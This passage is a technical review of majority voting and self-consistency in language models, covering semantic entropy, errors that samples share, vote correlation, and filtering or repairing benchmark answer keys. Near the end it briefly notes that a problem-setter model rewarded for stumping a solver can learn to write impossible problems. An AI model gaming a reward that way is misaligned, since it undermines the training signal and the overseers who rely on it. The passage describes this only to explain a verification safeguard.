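Choosing a response at random does well here because the largest group usually contains most of the responses. Universal self-consistency improved on random choice by only two to four points. The majority was not especially hard to find, since Oh and Lee's own method, which compares learned numerical summaries of the responses, reached 93.0% with Llama-3.1-8B. On short-answer questions, universal self-consistency was less accurate than ordinary voting for the two smaller models (67.7% against 72.2% for Llama-3.1-8B) and about as accurate for the largest.

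Oh and Lee note that when the method picks a better response than the majority's, it often does so by reasoning about the question. The model then acts as a judge, and its choice is not evidence that the samples agreed. The order of the responses may also affect the choice. Chen and colleagues shuffled them and found little effect, but *Training-free LLM Verification via Recycling Few-shot Examples* (2025) reports signs that GPT-4o mini favoured certain positions.

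### Grouping by meaning and semantic entropy

Another approach counts answers by meaning. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) group two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. They compare answers in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together. They use a language model to check for entailment.

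Semantic entropy measures how widely the samples spread over the groups. In its simplest version, with p_c as the share of samples in group c, it is

SE = −Σ_c p_c ln p_c

If ten samples all mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two meanings, it is 0.69, and if all ten differ in meaning, it is 2.30. The entropy shows which questions produce unstable answers but, unlike a vote, doesn't select an answer. Farquhar and colleagues developed the measure to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change arbitrarily from sample to sample. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes give the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

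Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using ten samples per question. When one wrong and one correct answer were picked at random, semantic entropy was higher for the wrong one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for entropy based on exact wording. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old. Semantic entropy also can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because the entropy is then 0. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly say that the measure isn't meant to catch such errors.

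The grouping step can wrongly separate answers that agree. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some samples gave "1998" while others gave "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the samples formed two groups and the model looked uncertain. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) describes a more extreme case. Asked for the capital of Australia, the model kept answering Canberra but added different invented details. Because of these details, the answers didn't entail each other, and the entropy was close to its maximum. The solution was to extract a short answer from each sample and group only those.

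Grouping can also merge answers that differ. *Anchor and Check* (2026) audited 200 merged pairs and found that 8% were clearly wrong. On the two short-answer tasks in that test, agreement predicted errors slightly less well when a small entailment model grouped the answers than when plain text matching did. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), automatic grouping methods agreed with a human rater on roughly 80–90% of pairs.

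The differences that matter between answers depend on the question. A year fully answers "In which year did the service launch?" but not "On what date did the service launch?". Whoever sets up the grouping therefore has to specify how precise an answer must be, which a general entailment model cannot do.

### Voting on claims and edits

A long text can be right in some places and wrong in others, so a vote on the whole text is too coarse. *DECK* (2026) proposes measuring the consistency of each claim as the share of samples that contain a matching claim. *Atomic Self-Consistency for Better Long Form Generations* (2024) uses similar counts to build a new answer, splitting the samples into sentences, grouping similar ones, and merging the parts that recur. Splitting by sentence takes little compute, but a sentence may contain one true claim and one false one, and the method must keep or drop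 both. *DECK*, whose experiments use only short answers, describes matching claims across paraphrased samples as an open problem.

Another difficulty is that a sample can omit a claim without contradicting it. Farquhar and colleagues noted that resampling a sentence from a biography might produce one sample about the person's family and another about the person's profession. They therefore had a model turn each claim into questions that the claim would answer, and sampled three new answers to each question. On 150 claims by GPT-4 about 21 people, the resulting entropy identified false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was true. The extra step can introduce errors, because a vague question may get varying answers even if the original claim is true.

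Edits are easier to compare because they all apply to the same starting text. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, had models correct each sentence eight times. A program listed the changes in each version, such as "start" to "starts", and counted how many versions contained each one:

count(e) = Σᵢ 1(e ∈ Eᵢ), keeping e if count(e) ≥ τ

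Here Eᵢ is the set of edits in version i, and τ is a threshold that Goto and colleagues chose for each dataset using sentences with known corrections. Two versions agree on an edit if the program extracts the same change from both.

The method works best on text with few errors, where models tend to change too much. On one such set of English web text, voting raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's edits that were correct from 19.8%, with a single correction at temperature 0, to 37.9%. But the share of necessary edits that it made fell from 61.5% to 33.1%, because τ was 8 and so one version without an edit was enough to block it. The overall score, which gives more weight to avoiding wrong edits, still rose from 22.9 to 36.9. On German and Romanian sets that needed many corrections, voting mostly lowered the scores. Edits that appeared in more versions tended to be correct more often.

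Edit voting could also help repair test items, but the accepted edits may be incompatible. Suppose the question about the €80 jacket has the wrong key, C (€80). One repair changes the key to B (€75). Another changes the price cut from 25% to 20%, which makes €80 correct. If four of eight versions make the first repair, the other four make the second, and τ is 4, the vote accepts both. The jacket then costs €80 but the key is €75, so the item is still wrong even though every version was sound. With a threshold above half, any two accepted edits appear together in at least one version, but three or more may not all appear together in any version. Structured outputs have a similar problem, and *Accurate and Consistent Graph Model Generation from Text with Large Language Models* (2025) argues that purely model-based extensions of self-consistency are unsuitable when the parts must satisfy strict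 constraints.

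## When samples agree on a wrong answer

If a model answers the question about the €80 jacket 16 times and gives €80 every time, the vote returns a wrong answer with an agreement rate of 100%. Tan, Sun and colleagues call this a self-consistent error in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They sampled one answer from a model at temperature 0 and 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error only if all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as an inconsistent error otherwise.

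Larger models do not seem to make fewer of these errors. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on trivia and science questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

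Tan and colleagues measured how badly semantic entropy misses such errors using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent errors and 0.46 when they were all self-consistent. Across four models and both question sets, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

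Scores can fall below 0.5 because a self-consistent error has an entropy close to zero by definition, while some correct answers have a few samples that differ, so the detector rates those correct answers as more doubtful. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better, but the AUROC of this method also fell on the Llama science questions, from 0.76 to 0.63.

### How well agreement predicts correctness

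Samples often agree only partially, so it matters how closely the agreement rate tracks correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computer science course had drawn from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question in each run. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The rank correlation between the agreement rate and whether the majority was right was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but only between 0.20 and 0.59.

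High agreement was least informative for the largest model, GPT-4.1. On GPQA Diamond, its agreement rate was at least 80% in 77% of runs, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62% of runs on the same questions, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. Overall accuracy was 48% for GPT-4.1 and 52% for GPT-4.1 mini. Chain-of-thought prompting reduced the mini model's error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

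The participants wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison with fixed versions on 48 questions. Both models scored 48%, and GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more. A few of the confident "errors" may be correct answers to questions with wrong answer keys. The GPT-4.1 models are dated, but Ding found a similar pattern in a small test of Claude models. Opus 4.7 had the highest agreement and scored 58%, while Sonnet 4.6 scored 63%. With only 48 questions, that difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

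On multiple-choice questions, samples can agree on an option's letter rather than its content. To test this, Ding drew 50 samples for each of 48 questions with the options in their original order and in two random orders. GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The uncertainty ranges for the mini model overlap, so the size of its drop is unclear. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 35% of questions for the mini model and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose D only about 15% of the time, regardless of which answer was there. Some of the agreement evidently came from the position of the options.

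Even a weak signal can save money. In Ding's simulation, a rule that stops sampling once the answers agree used 60% fewer samples than a vote over all 50, with the same error rate.

### How voting can hurt most questions and still raise the average

Bahuguna, in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, sampled two small models 64 times on each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Compared with taking a single sample, voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

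Three invented questions show how this can happen. On two of them, the model picks the correct option 30% of the time but picks one of the wrong options more often. On the third, it picks the correct option 40% of the time, more than any other. A single sample is right 33.3% of the time on average. With enough votes, the most common answer is always wrong on the first two questions and always right on the third, so voting lowers accuracy on two of the three questions while the average stays at 33.3%. In the real data, the worst losses were 46 and 47 percentage points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

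Agreement among samples was a poor guide here to which questions voting harms, and so to when a system should use a single sample instead. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, the majority was right on 52.5% of questions. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly below the 30.4% for its questions with the least agreement, although Llama was barely better than guessing on this test. Bahuguna also tried accepting the majority of eight samples if at least 75% of them agreed, and otherwise taking a vote over 64. Qwen scored 36.8% with this rule and 36.9% when every question got a 64-sample vote. As in Ding's simulation, the rule saved samples (over a third of them) but didn't improve the answers.

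### The effective number of votes

Error correlation is a more general way to describe samples that fail together. Let r be the correlation, across questions, between whether one sample is correct and whether another is. If r is 0, an error in one sample tells us nothing about the other. If r is 1, the two are always right or wrong together. When N votes each have variance v, their average has variance v[1 + (N − 1)r]/N. Setting this equal to the variance for independent votes, v/N_eff, gives the effective number of votes:

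N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Nitarach (2026) points out in *Model Capability Dominates* that eight votes at r = 0.3 count as only 2.6 independent votes. More sampling helps little, because the effective number of votes can never exceed 1/r, which is 3.3 here.

Samples drawn separately can still be correlated. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, explain that the draws are independent for any given question but share the model's ability on that question. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy p is 60%. The correlation is the variance of accuracy between questions divided by p(1 − p), or 0.09/0.24 = 0.375, so eight votes count as about 2.2 independent votes.

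The formula describes the precision of the average vote and does not predict accuracy. If the questions in this example have only two possible answers, voting over many samples will bring accuracy to 100% on the first half of the questions and 0% on the second half. Overall accuracy then falls from 60% to 50%, even though the formula gives an effective sample size greater than one.

The formula can also be too pessimistic. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) describes voters who all copy one common answer with some probability and otherwise vote independently. If there are 25 such voters, each right 60% of the time, and the chance of copying is 30%, the correlation is 0.3. The formula then gives about three effective votes, and the majority of three independent votes would be right 65% of the time. The actual majority is right 77% of the time, because it is right in 60% of the copied cases and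 85% of the others.

The effective number of votes is more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Yu, Zhang and colleagues report that three families of models had reached 96–98% of their ceiling by 32 votes on the GSM8K word problems, which implies a ceiling of only about two effective votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten repeated ratings by one model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

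### Where wrong agreement comes from

When 40 of 50 samples give the same wrong answer, the model may simply assign that answer a high probability, so that independent draws keep producing it. Alternatively, the samples in a run may not be independent. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to find out how much of the agreement the first explanation could account for.

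Many of the questions had several runs in the data. For each run with a wrong majority, Zhang and colleagues used the other runs on the same question to estimate how often the model gave the right answer and each wrong one. They then simulated independent votes with these probabilities and kept the simulations in which a wrong answer won. The agreement rate in these simulations was 81–93% of the real rate on GPQA Diamond and 59–78% on AIME.

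Zhang and colleagues also collected their own samples from five Qwen and Gemma models, using one prompt and four runs of 32 votes per question. In these runs, a stable preference reproduced nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers on both benchmarks. The shortfall on AIME in Ding's data may be due to the participants' different prompts, since a model's most common wrong answer could change with the prompt. A simulation that let preferences vary between runs more than made up the shortfall. However, the two datasets differ in both models and procedure, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

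Agreement on a wrong answer, then, mostly looks like independent sampling from a lopsided distribution. The simulations can't show why the model prefers that answer. The training data could contain a misconception, the option could be especially tempting, or the answer key could be wrong.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Reasoning can change which answers a model is most likely to give, but comparisons between reasoning models and other models are hard to interpret because the models also differ in training and size. Althoubi avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing its parameters. The 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions each answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Four other models answered the same problems, bringing the total to 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3. The problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500,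 AIME and AMC contain mathematics problems with open answers, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice.

Althoubi measured how often wrong answers coincide with a collision index. If n samples for a problem are wrong, and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

C = Σₐ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

The index is the probability that two different wrong samples, picked at random, give the same answer. Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, four with one answer and two with another. The index is then (4 × 3 + 2 × 1)/(6 × 5) = 14/30, or about 0.47. It would be 1 if all six matched and 0 if they all differed. Only problems with at least two wrong samples count towards the average.

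A high index makes a wrong answer more likely to win the vote, but only if the model gets the problem wrong often enough. Althoubi therefore also counted the problems in the "danger zone", where fewer than half of the samples were correct. The table gives both measures, first with reasoning off, then with it on.

| Benchmark | Collision index, 8B | Collision index, 32B | Problems at risk, 8B | Problems at risk, 32B |
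|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 | 11.4% → 3.4% | 11.8% → 3.0% |
| AIME | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 | 79.8% → 17.0% | 78.7% → 13.9% |
| AMC | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 | 30.5% → 6.0% | 31.4% → 4.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 | 47.0% → 33.9% | 38.8% → 27.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 | 21.4% → 15.0% | 18.6% → 11.4% |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on than with it off. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave 339 distinct answers with reasoning and 522 without. A smaller number of distinct answers doesn't fully explain the effect, because on the multiple-choice questions both modes used all the available options and reasoning still concentrated the errors on some of them. A fixed bias toward certain letters can't explain the change either, because the weights and the prompt were the same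 in both modes.

A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the two averages cover different problems. The remaining errors might coincide more often only because those problems are harder or have more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had too few such problems, and reasoning increased the index in the other nine. The individual estimates are imprecise, and four of the original ten differences have uncertainty ranges that include zero. The conclusion depends on the consistent direction of the differences, which is reasonable evidence for Qwen3 but comes from only two models.

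The reduction in problems at risk is just as consistent and much more precise. Their share fell on average from 36.9% to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. Reasoning therefore makes the remaining errors more alike, but leaves far fewer problems on which a wrong answer could win the vote.

At first sight, voting seems to help much less when models reason. Going from one sample to eight on MATH-500 added 1.1 percentage points on average for the four reasoning models (including Qwen3 with reasoning on) and 3.5 for the four others. But the reasoning models had less room to improve. Althoubi divided each gain by the distance from the single-sample score to 100%:

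share of available gain = (accuracy with 8 votes − accuracy with 1) / (1 − accuracy with 1)

Both groups captured a quarter of the available gain. The comparison within Qwen3 is cleaner and gives the same result. The smaller version rose from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning, which was 31% of the available gain, and from 84.4% to 89.4% without it, which was 32%. The larger version captured 29% with reasoning and 30% without. These results are from MATH-500, the benchmark on which Althoubi fitted the confidence signals discussed below. On the other four benchmarks together, the reasoning group captured 16% of the available gain and the other group 9%.

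Concentrated errors may make voting less accurate on hard problems. When some samples were correct but fewer than half, voting found the right answer 9.8% of the time for the reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. Such problems are rare for reasoning models, and the difference could be chance. Voting gives a wrong answer less often with a reasoning model, but when it does, the agreement rate is more likely to be high.

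### Weighting votes by confidence

An obvious remedy is to give more weight to samples in which the model seems more confident. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found no benefit from weighting by output probability. Althoubi later tested the idea more broadly, using six signals such as the probability of the answer tokens, the length of the reasoning and the number of hedging words, as well as a fitted combination of all six. The seven methods, eight models (counting each Qwen3 mode as a model) and five benchmarks give 280 combinations.

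Weighted voting did not significantly beat plain voting in any of the 280 comparisons after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, it looked significantly better in only five, fewer than the roughly 14 expected by chance. The weights rarely had an effect, because the two methods agreed 98.5% of the time. When they disagreed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

Bahuguna's measurements suggest why token probabilities help so little. For each sample from Qwen2.5-7B, he compared the probability of the chosen letter with that of the next most likely option. Even among samples that disagreed with the majority, the typical odds in favour of the chosen letter were at least 780 million to one. The reasoning has apparently settled the answer before the model writes the letter. When Bahuguna pooled all the questions, samples with wide margins were somewhat more often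 correct, but he found no detectable difference among samples for the same question, which is the comparison that matters for voting.

In Althoubi's fitted combination for Qwen3-8B, a higher probability for the answer tokens counted in favour of an answer when reasoning was off, but against it when reasoning was on. This reversal did not occur for the 32B version.

These results don't rule out every use of confidence. Althoubi used only eight samples per problem and did not test discarding low-confidence samples before the vote. Bahuguna also notes that Taubenfeld and colleagues (2025), who developed a confidence-weighted vote, found signals that could distinguish correct from incorrect samples for the same question.

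### Varying the prompt

If samples fail together because they share a prompt, different prompts might make their errors less alike. Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with five models on 12 benchmarks. Varying the prompt template reduced the error correlation in 55 of the 60 model-benchmark combinations, by 16% on average. The effect was consistent but modest. A 16% reduction from r = 0.3 would raise the effective number of votes from 2.6 to 2.9 for eight votes, and the ceiling from 3.3 to 4.0.

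A new prompt can also make each sample less accurate. Nitarach had gpt-oss-120b attempt 50 olympiad-level problems eight times each, with instructions such as "small cases first" or "work backwards" for some of the attempts. With the ordinary prompt, the vote solved between 34 and 42 problems per run, with an average of 39.3 over 21 runs. Three mixtures of prompts solved 40, 40 and 38. When all eight attempts used the same alternative strategy, the scores were mostly lower. One strategy scored 41, then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it. Nitarach ran each mixture only once, so a small benefit remains possible, but there is no sign of a large one. Switching to the smaller gpt-oss-20b had a much larger effect, lowering the average to 31.

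Rewording the question may not reveal a stable error either. Bahuguna summarises a separate 2026 paper by Zhang and others, who asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several wordings with the same meaning. The models were right about nine times in ten, but 60% of their errors had a consistency of at least 0.8 across the wordings. This is evidence that the problem is not confined to small or old models.

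Variation should help most when it changes whatever the wrong agreement depends on. If samples agree because of an option's position, shuffling the options will break up the agreement. If the model has the wrong fact, it will probably choose the same wrong answer in any position.

### Asking several models

A second model may not have the same misconception. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared more than 350 models, seems to conflict with this finding. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice would give 33%.

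The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. The 9.6% is a share of all of Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama got right. Kim and colleagues considered only questions that both models got wrong. A second model can expose many errors, but agreement between two models is still weak evidence that both are right. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing only strong models may reduce the variety that voting depends on.

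In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested majority voting with 15 models and 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help.

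That conclusion is too strong. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and finding out which model is best requires questions with trustworthy answer keys. The vote also gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same influence as Gemini. Manrique and colleagues stress that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and take this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the 98.4% figure is almost no evidence of what the models know.

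Other measurements show that a panel of models provides less independent evidence than its size suggests. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) found that five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, and the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a similar result for judges.

A second model can also help without voting. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect errors from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For Llama-3.1-8B's self-consistent errors on the science questions, this classifier reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for semantic entropy. They then had a different model read Llama's answers. Combining the first classifier's score with one based on the second model's activations raised the AUROC to 0.87. This combination improved detection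 of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested. The method needs access to both models' activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

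## Using agreement to check and filter answer keys

Repeated sampling is an obvious way to look for wrong answer keys cheaply when test items are generated by the thousand. A model answers each finished question several times without seeing the key, and software compares the answers with one another or with the key. The new answers will usually differ from the key if it came from a one-off mistake in the original rationale. But if the model makes the same mistake nearly every time, the answers will match the wrong key and the item will stay in the test.

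### Five filters

Developers use the samples in at least five ways, and each has its own typical errors.

| Filter | Rule | Wrong keys it tends to keep | Sound items it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Keep the item if the agreement rate is high enough, say 50% | Errors that most samples repeat | Hard items with scattered answers |
| Answer-consistency | Keep the item if the vote matches the key written with it | Errors that the key shares with the vote | Hard items on which the vote is wrong |
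| Rationale comparison | If the vote and the key differ, the model compares their rationales and picks one | Shared errors, and new ones when the model picks wrongly | None, though a sound item can end up with a wrong key |
| Accept-if-any | Keep the item if at least one of k samples matches the key | Shared errors, and wrong keys that one sample hits by luck | Items the model never solves |
| Human review | A person checks items on which models contradict the key | Errors that the models share with the key | Few, if the reviewer judges well |

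The threshold filter measures only how often the samples agree with each other. Suppose the question about the €80 jacket has €80 as its key and all ten samples answer €75. The agreement rate is 100%, so the item passes, and its key stays wrong unless it is also replaced with the majority answer. Answer-consistency would reject this item, but it sets no minimum level of agreement, so a key with three votes out of ten passes if no other answer gets more than two.

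None of the automatic filters is good at finding faulty options. If option D becomes "€5 less than at the start", B and D are both right, but most samples may still give B, which matches the key. If option B becomes €76, no option is right, but the samples may still give B because €76 is the nearest value.

Accept-if-any, the most lenient rule, keeps a question if any attempt at it matches the answer key. *Aryabhata 2* (Rastogi, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 1.36 million existing questions from PhysicsWallah, an Indian exam-preparation company. GPT-OSS-120B wrote a solution to each question, and a judge compared its final answer with the key. The first attempt matched for about 80% of the questions. Four further attempts produced at least one match for another 8%, and sixteen more did so for another 4%.

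This rule keeps hard questions, because one matching answer in 21 attempts is enough, but it can also keep questions with wrong keys. If each attempt has a 5% chance of matching a particular wrong key, that key passes 66% of the time over 21 attempts (1 − 0.95²¹), though it would almost never win a vote. Wrong keys should be most common among the questions accepted last, since the first five attempts at those all failed to match the key.

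### What filtering gained in training

Yu and colleagues compared several filters on questions that Qwen3-4B wrote and solved with chain of thought. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the items each filter kept and measured its average accuracy on the four benchmarks from their comparison of generation methods. A stricter filter leaves fewer items, so they repeated the training with 893 items per set.

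| Filter | Items kept | Accuracy after training | Accuracy with 893 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Threshold of 50% | 4,034 | 55.1% | about 53% |
| Reward model | 2,419 | 56.2% | about 53% |
| Answer-consistency | 2,926 | 57.2% | 54.2% |

Answer-consistency did best even though it discarded over 40% of the items, and it still did best when all the sets were the same size. The model trained on 10,000 items that passed the filter reached 58.7% accuracy. As before, these figures measure the trained model, not the answer keys.

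The reward-model filter uses a separate model, trained to rate responses, to score each sample, and the lowest score determines whether the question is kept. This filter doesn't check whether answers agree, yet its result was only one point below that of the answer-consistency filter. Some of the benefit of filtering may therefore come from removing unclear or unsuitable questions, regardless of whether their keys are correct.

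The vote was also better at rejecting items than at supplying keys. For one set of questions, Yu and colleagues took the keys from either a single solution or a majority vote. Accuracy after training was 53.4% with single solutions and 53.6% with votes. With the 50% threshold applied, the figures were 55.5% and 54.5%.

Yu and colleagues assume that the rejected items were either wrongly labelled or too difficult. They had little reason to separate the two, since neither kind is much use in training. In a test, however, a difficult question with a correct key is valuable, and throwing it out with the wrongly labelled ones changes what the test measures.

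### Repairing keys by comparing rationales

Yuan and colleagues designed BenchMaker to keep, rather than discard, items whose answer key differs from the model's most common answer. After the stepwise checks, the model answers the question several times. If its most common answer contradicts the key, the model compares the rationales for the two answers and chooses which answer to keep. Yuan and colleagues used a direct comparison because earlier research had found that judges are more accurate when they compare two texts than when they rate one alone.

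On the mathematics items, this step raised the judge model's validity score from 0.924 to 1.019, slightly above the human-written benchmark. It cost about a tenth of a US cent more per item. But the manual review found six faulty items among 80.

The sample is small, so the true rate could be quite different from 7.5%. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, is 3.5% to 15.4%, or 17 to 77 faulty items in a test of 500. The people checked items from the complete system, which has further steps to make the questions harder, so some of these faults may have entered after the rationales were compared. Three of the six faulty items had no correct option, and choosing between two rationales cannot fix that if both lead to wrong options.

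### How many wrong keys survive

In a hypothetical case, a generator writes 1,000 items, 200 of which have wrong keys. A filter keeps 680 (85%) of the 800 items with correct keys. The quality of the filtered set then depends on how many of the 200 wrong keys also pass.

| Share of wrong keys that pass | Wrong keys kept | Items kept | Share of kept items with wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 700 | 2.9% |
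| 50% | 100 | 780 | 12.8% |

The worse filter keeps more items, so a developer who looks only at the pass rate would prefer it. Nothing in the samples distinguishes the two cases. A person who checked 80 surviving items would find about two wrong keys in the first case and about ten in the second.

Which row is more realistic depends on how the wrong keys arose. Few should match a fresh vote if they are occasional slips, but most will if they come from stable misconceptions and the same model writes the keys and votes. *Tempo-Zero* (2026) measured how often voting fails on hard questions about program-generated videos, for which software can compute the correct answers. A vote over eight samples was wrong on 52.5% of 7,420 questions, and on 14.8% all eight samples chose the same wrong option.

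Even a filter that accepted only unanimous answers would have done badly there. The vote was right on at most 47.5% of the questions, so unanimous correct votes can't exceed that share, and at least 14.8/(14.8 + 47.5), or 24%, of the unanimous answers were wrong. The models had only 4 and 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones would presumably do better. But the problem also appears outside video. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, which makes agreement least reliable on the hard questions that are most useful for testing strong models.

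### What happens to the hard items

The 120 sound items that the filter discarded in the invented case are probably not a random sample. Suppose that 100 of the 800 sound items are hard and pass 15% of the time, while the other 700 pass 95% of the time. The filter still keeps 680 sound items, but only 15 of them are hard. Filtering therefore cuts the share of hard items among the sound ones from 12.5% to 2.2%.

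BenchMaker's items became easier as their validity scores improved. The test models' error rate on the hardest fifth of items fell from 0.628 to 0.557 with the stepwise checks, then to 0.515 after the comparison of rationales. Either drop could be due to fewer bad answer keys or fewer hard questions.

Faulty keys could account for the whole change in error rate. Suppose a share s of the original subset had faulty keys that no model ever matched, and the models' error rate on the rest was 0.515. Solving 0.515(1 − s) + s = 0.628 gives s = 23%. If the models matched the faulty keys a quarter of the time, as random guesses among four options would, s would have to be 48%. Either figure is possible, given that the validity score started at only 0.623.

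However, this shows only that the favourable explanation is possible. The stepwise checks may also have removed hard questions. The comparison of rationales has a different weakness. It changes keys but keeps the questions, so discarding hard items can't explain the second fall in the error rate. The rate would fall if the model replaced a wrong key with the right answer, but it would also fall if the model replaced a correct key with a popular wrong answer, because other models would often give that answer too. Telling these apart would require checking the changed keys by some other means, and Yuan and colleagues don't report such a check.

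Two further steps recovered the lost difficulty by showing the generator some of its hardest items so far and suggesting strategies for writing harder ones. The error rate rose to 0.768, slightly above the human-written benchmark's 0.752, but the validity score fell back from 1.019 to 0.930. Some of the regained difficulty may therefore come from faulty items.

### Disagreement as a measure of difficulty

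The same samples that check a key can also estimate how hard an item is. BenchMaker's difficulty label is the share of samples that differ from the key:

β = (1/T) Σⱼ 1(aⱼ ≠ k)

Here T is the number of samples, aⱼ is the answer in sample j, and k is the key. If seven of ten samples differ from the key, β is 0.7. The label tracks item difficulty much better than the model's own ratings do. On the language-understanding questions, its rank correlation with the test models' error rate was 0.415, compared with 0.089 for those ratings.

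Yet β rises whenever samples miss the key, which can happen because the question is hard or because the key is wrong. If the jacket question has €80 as its key and every sample correctly answers €75, β is 1, and one of the easiest items in the set gets the highest possible difficulty score. The correlation of 0.415 with the test models' error rate doesn't rule this out, because a wrong key raises both numbers.

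Looking at the distribution of the answers helps somewhat.

| Ten samples | β | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| All match the key | 0 | An easy item, or a shared error |
| Four match the key, the rest scatter | 0.6 | A hard item with a correct key |
| None matches, all give the same other answer | 1 | A wrong key, or a question with a tempting trap |
| None matches, the answers scatter | 1 | A very hard item, or an ill-defined one |

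The confusion gets worse when a system uses the label to choose examples or training data. BenchMaker shows the generator eight earlier items drawn from those with the highest β, so broken items could serve as examples for new ones. Rastogi and colleagues call a question "challenging" if none of four samples matches the key, and they reserve these questions for the last phase of training. A question with a wrong key that passed accept-if-any on a lucky match would very probably end up in that group.

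Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe the most extreme version. One model, the setter, earns a reward for problems that another model, the solver, gets wrong. An impossible problem earns the maximum reward, so the setter can learn to write nonsense. Lai and colleagues therefore check validity before they count difficulty:

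reward = 1(the verifier accepts the problem and its key) × (1 − the solver's accuracy)

For problems in integral calculus, the verifier can be SymPy, a computer algebra program. The setter supplies a function f and its proposed integral F. SymPy differentiates F and accepts the pair only if the result is f. This check is easy even when finding the integral is very hard, and it doesn't depend on how many models would give the same answer.

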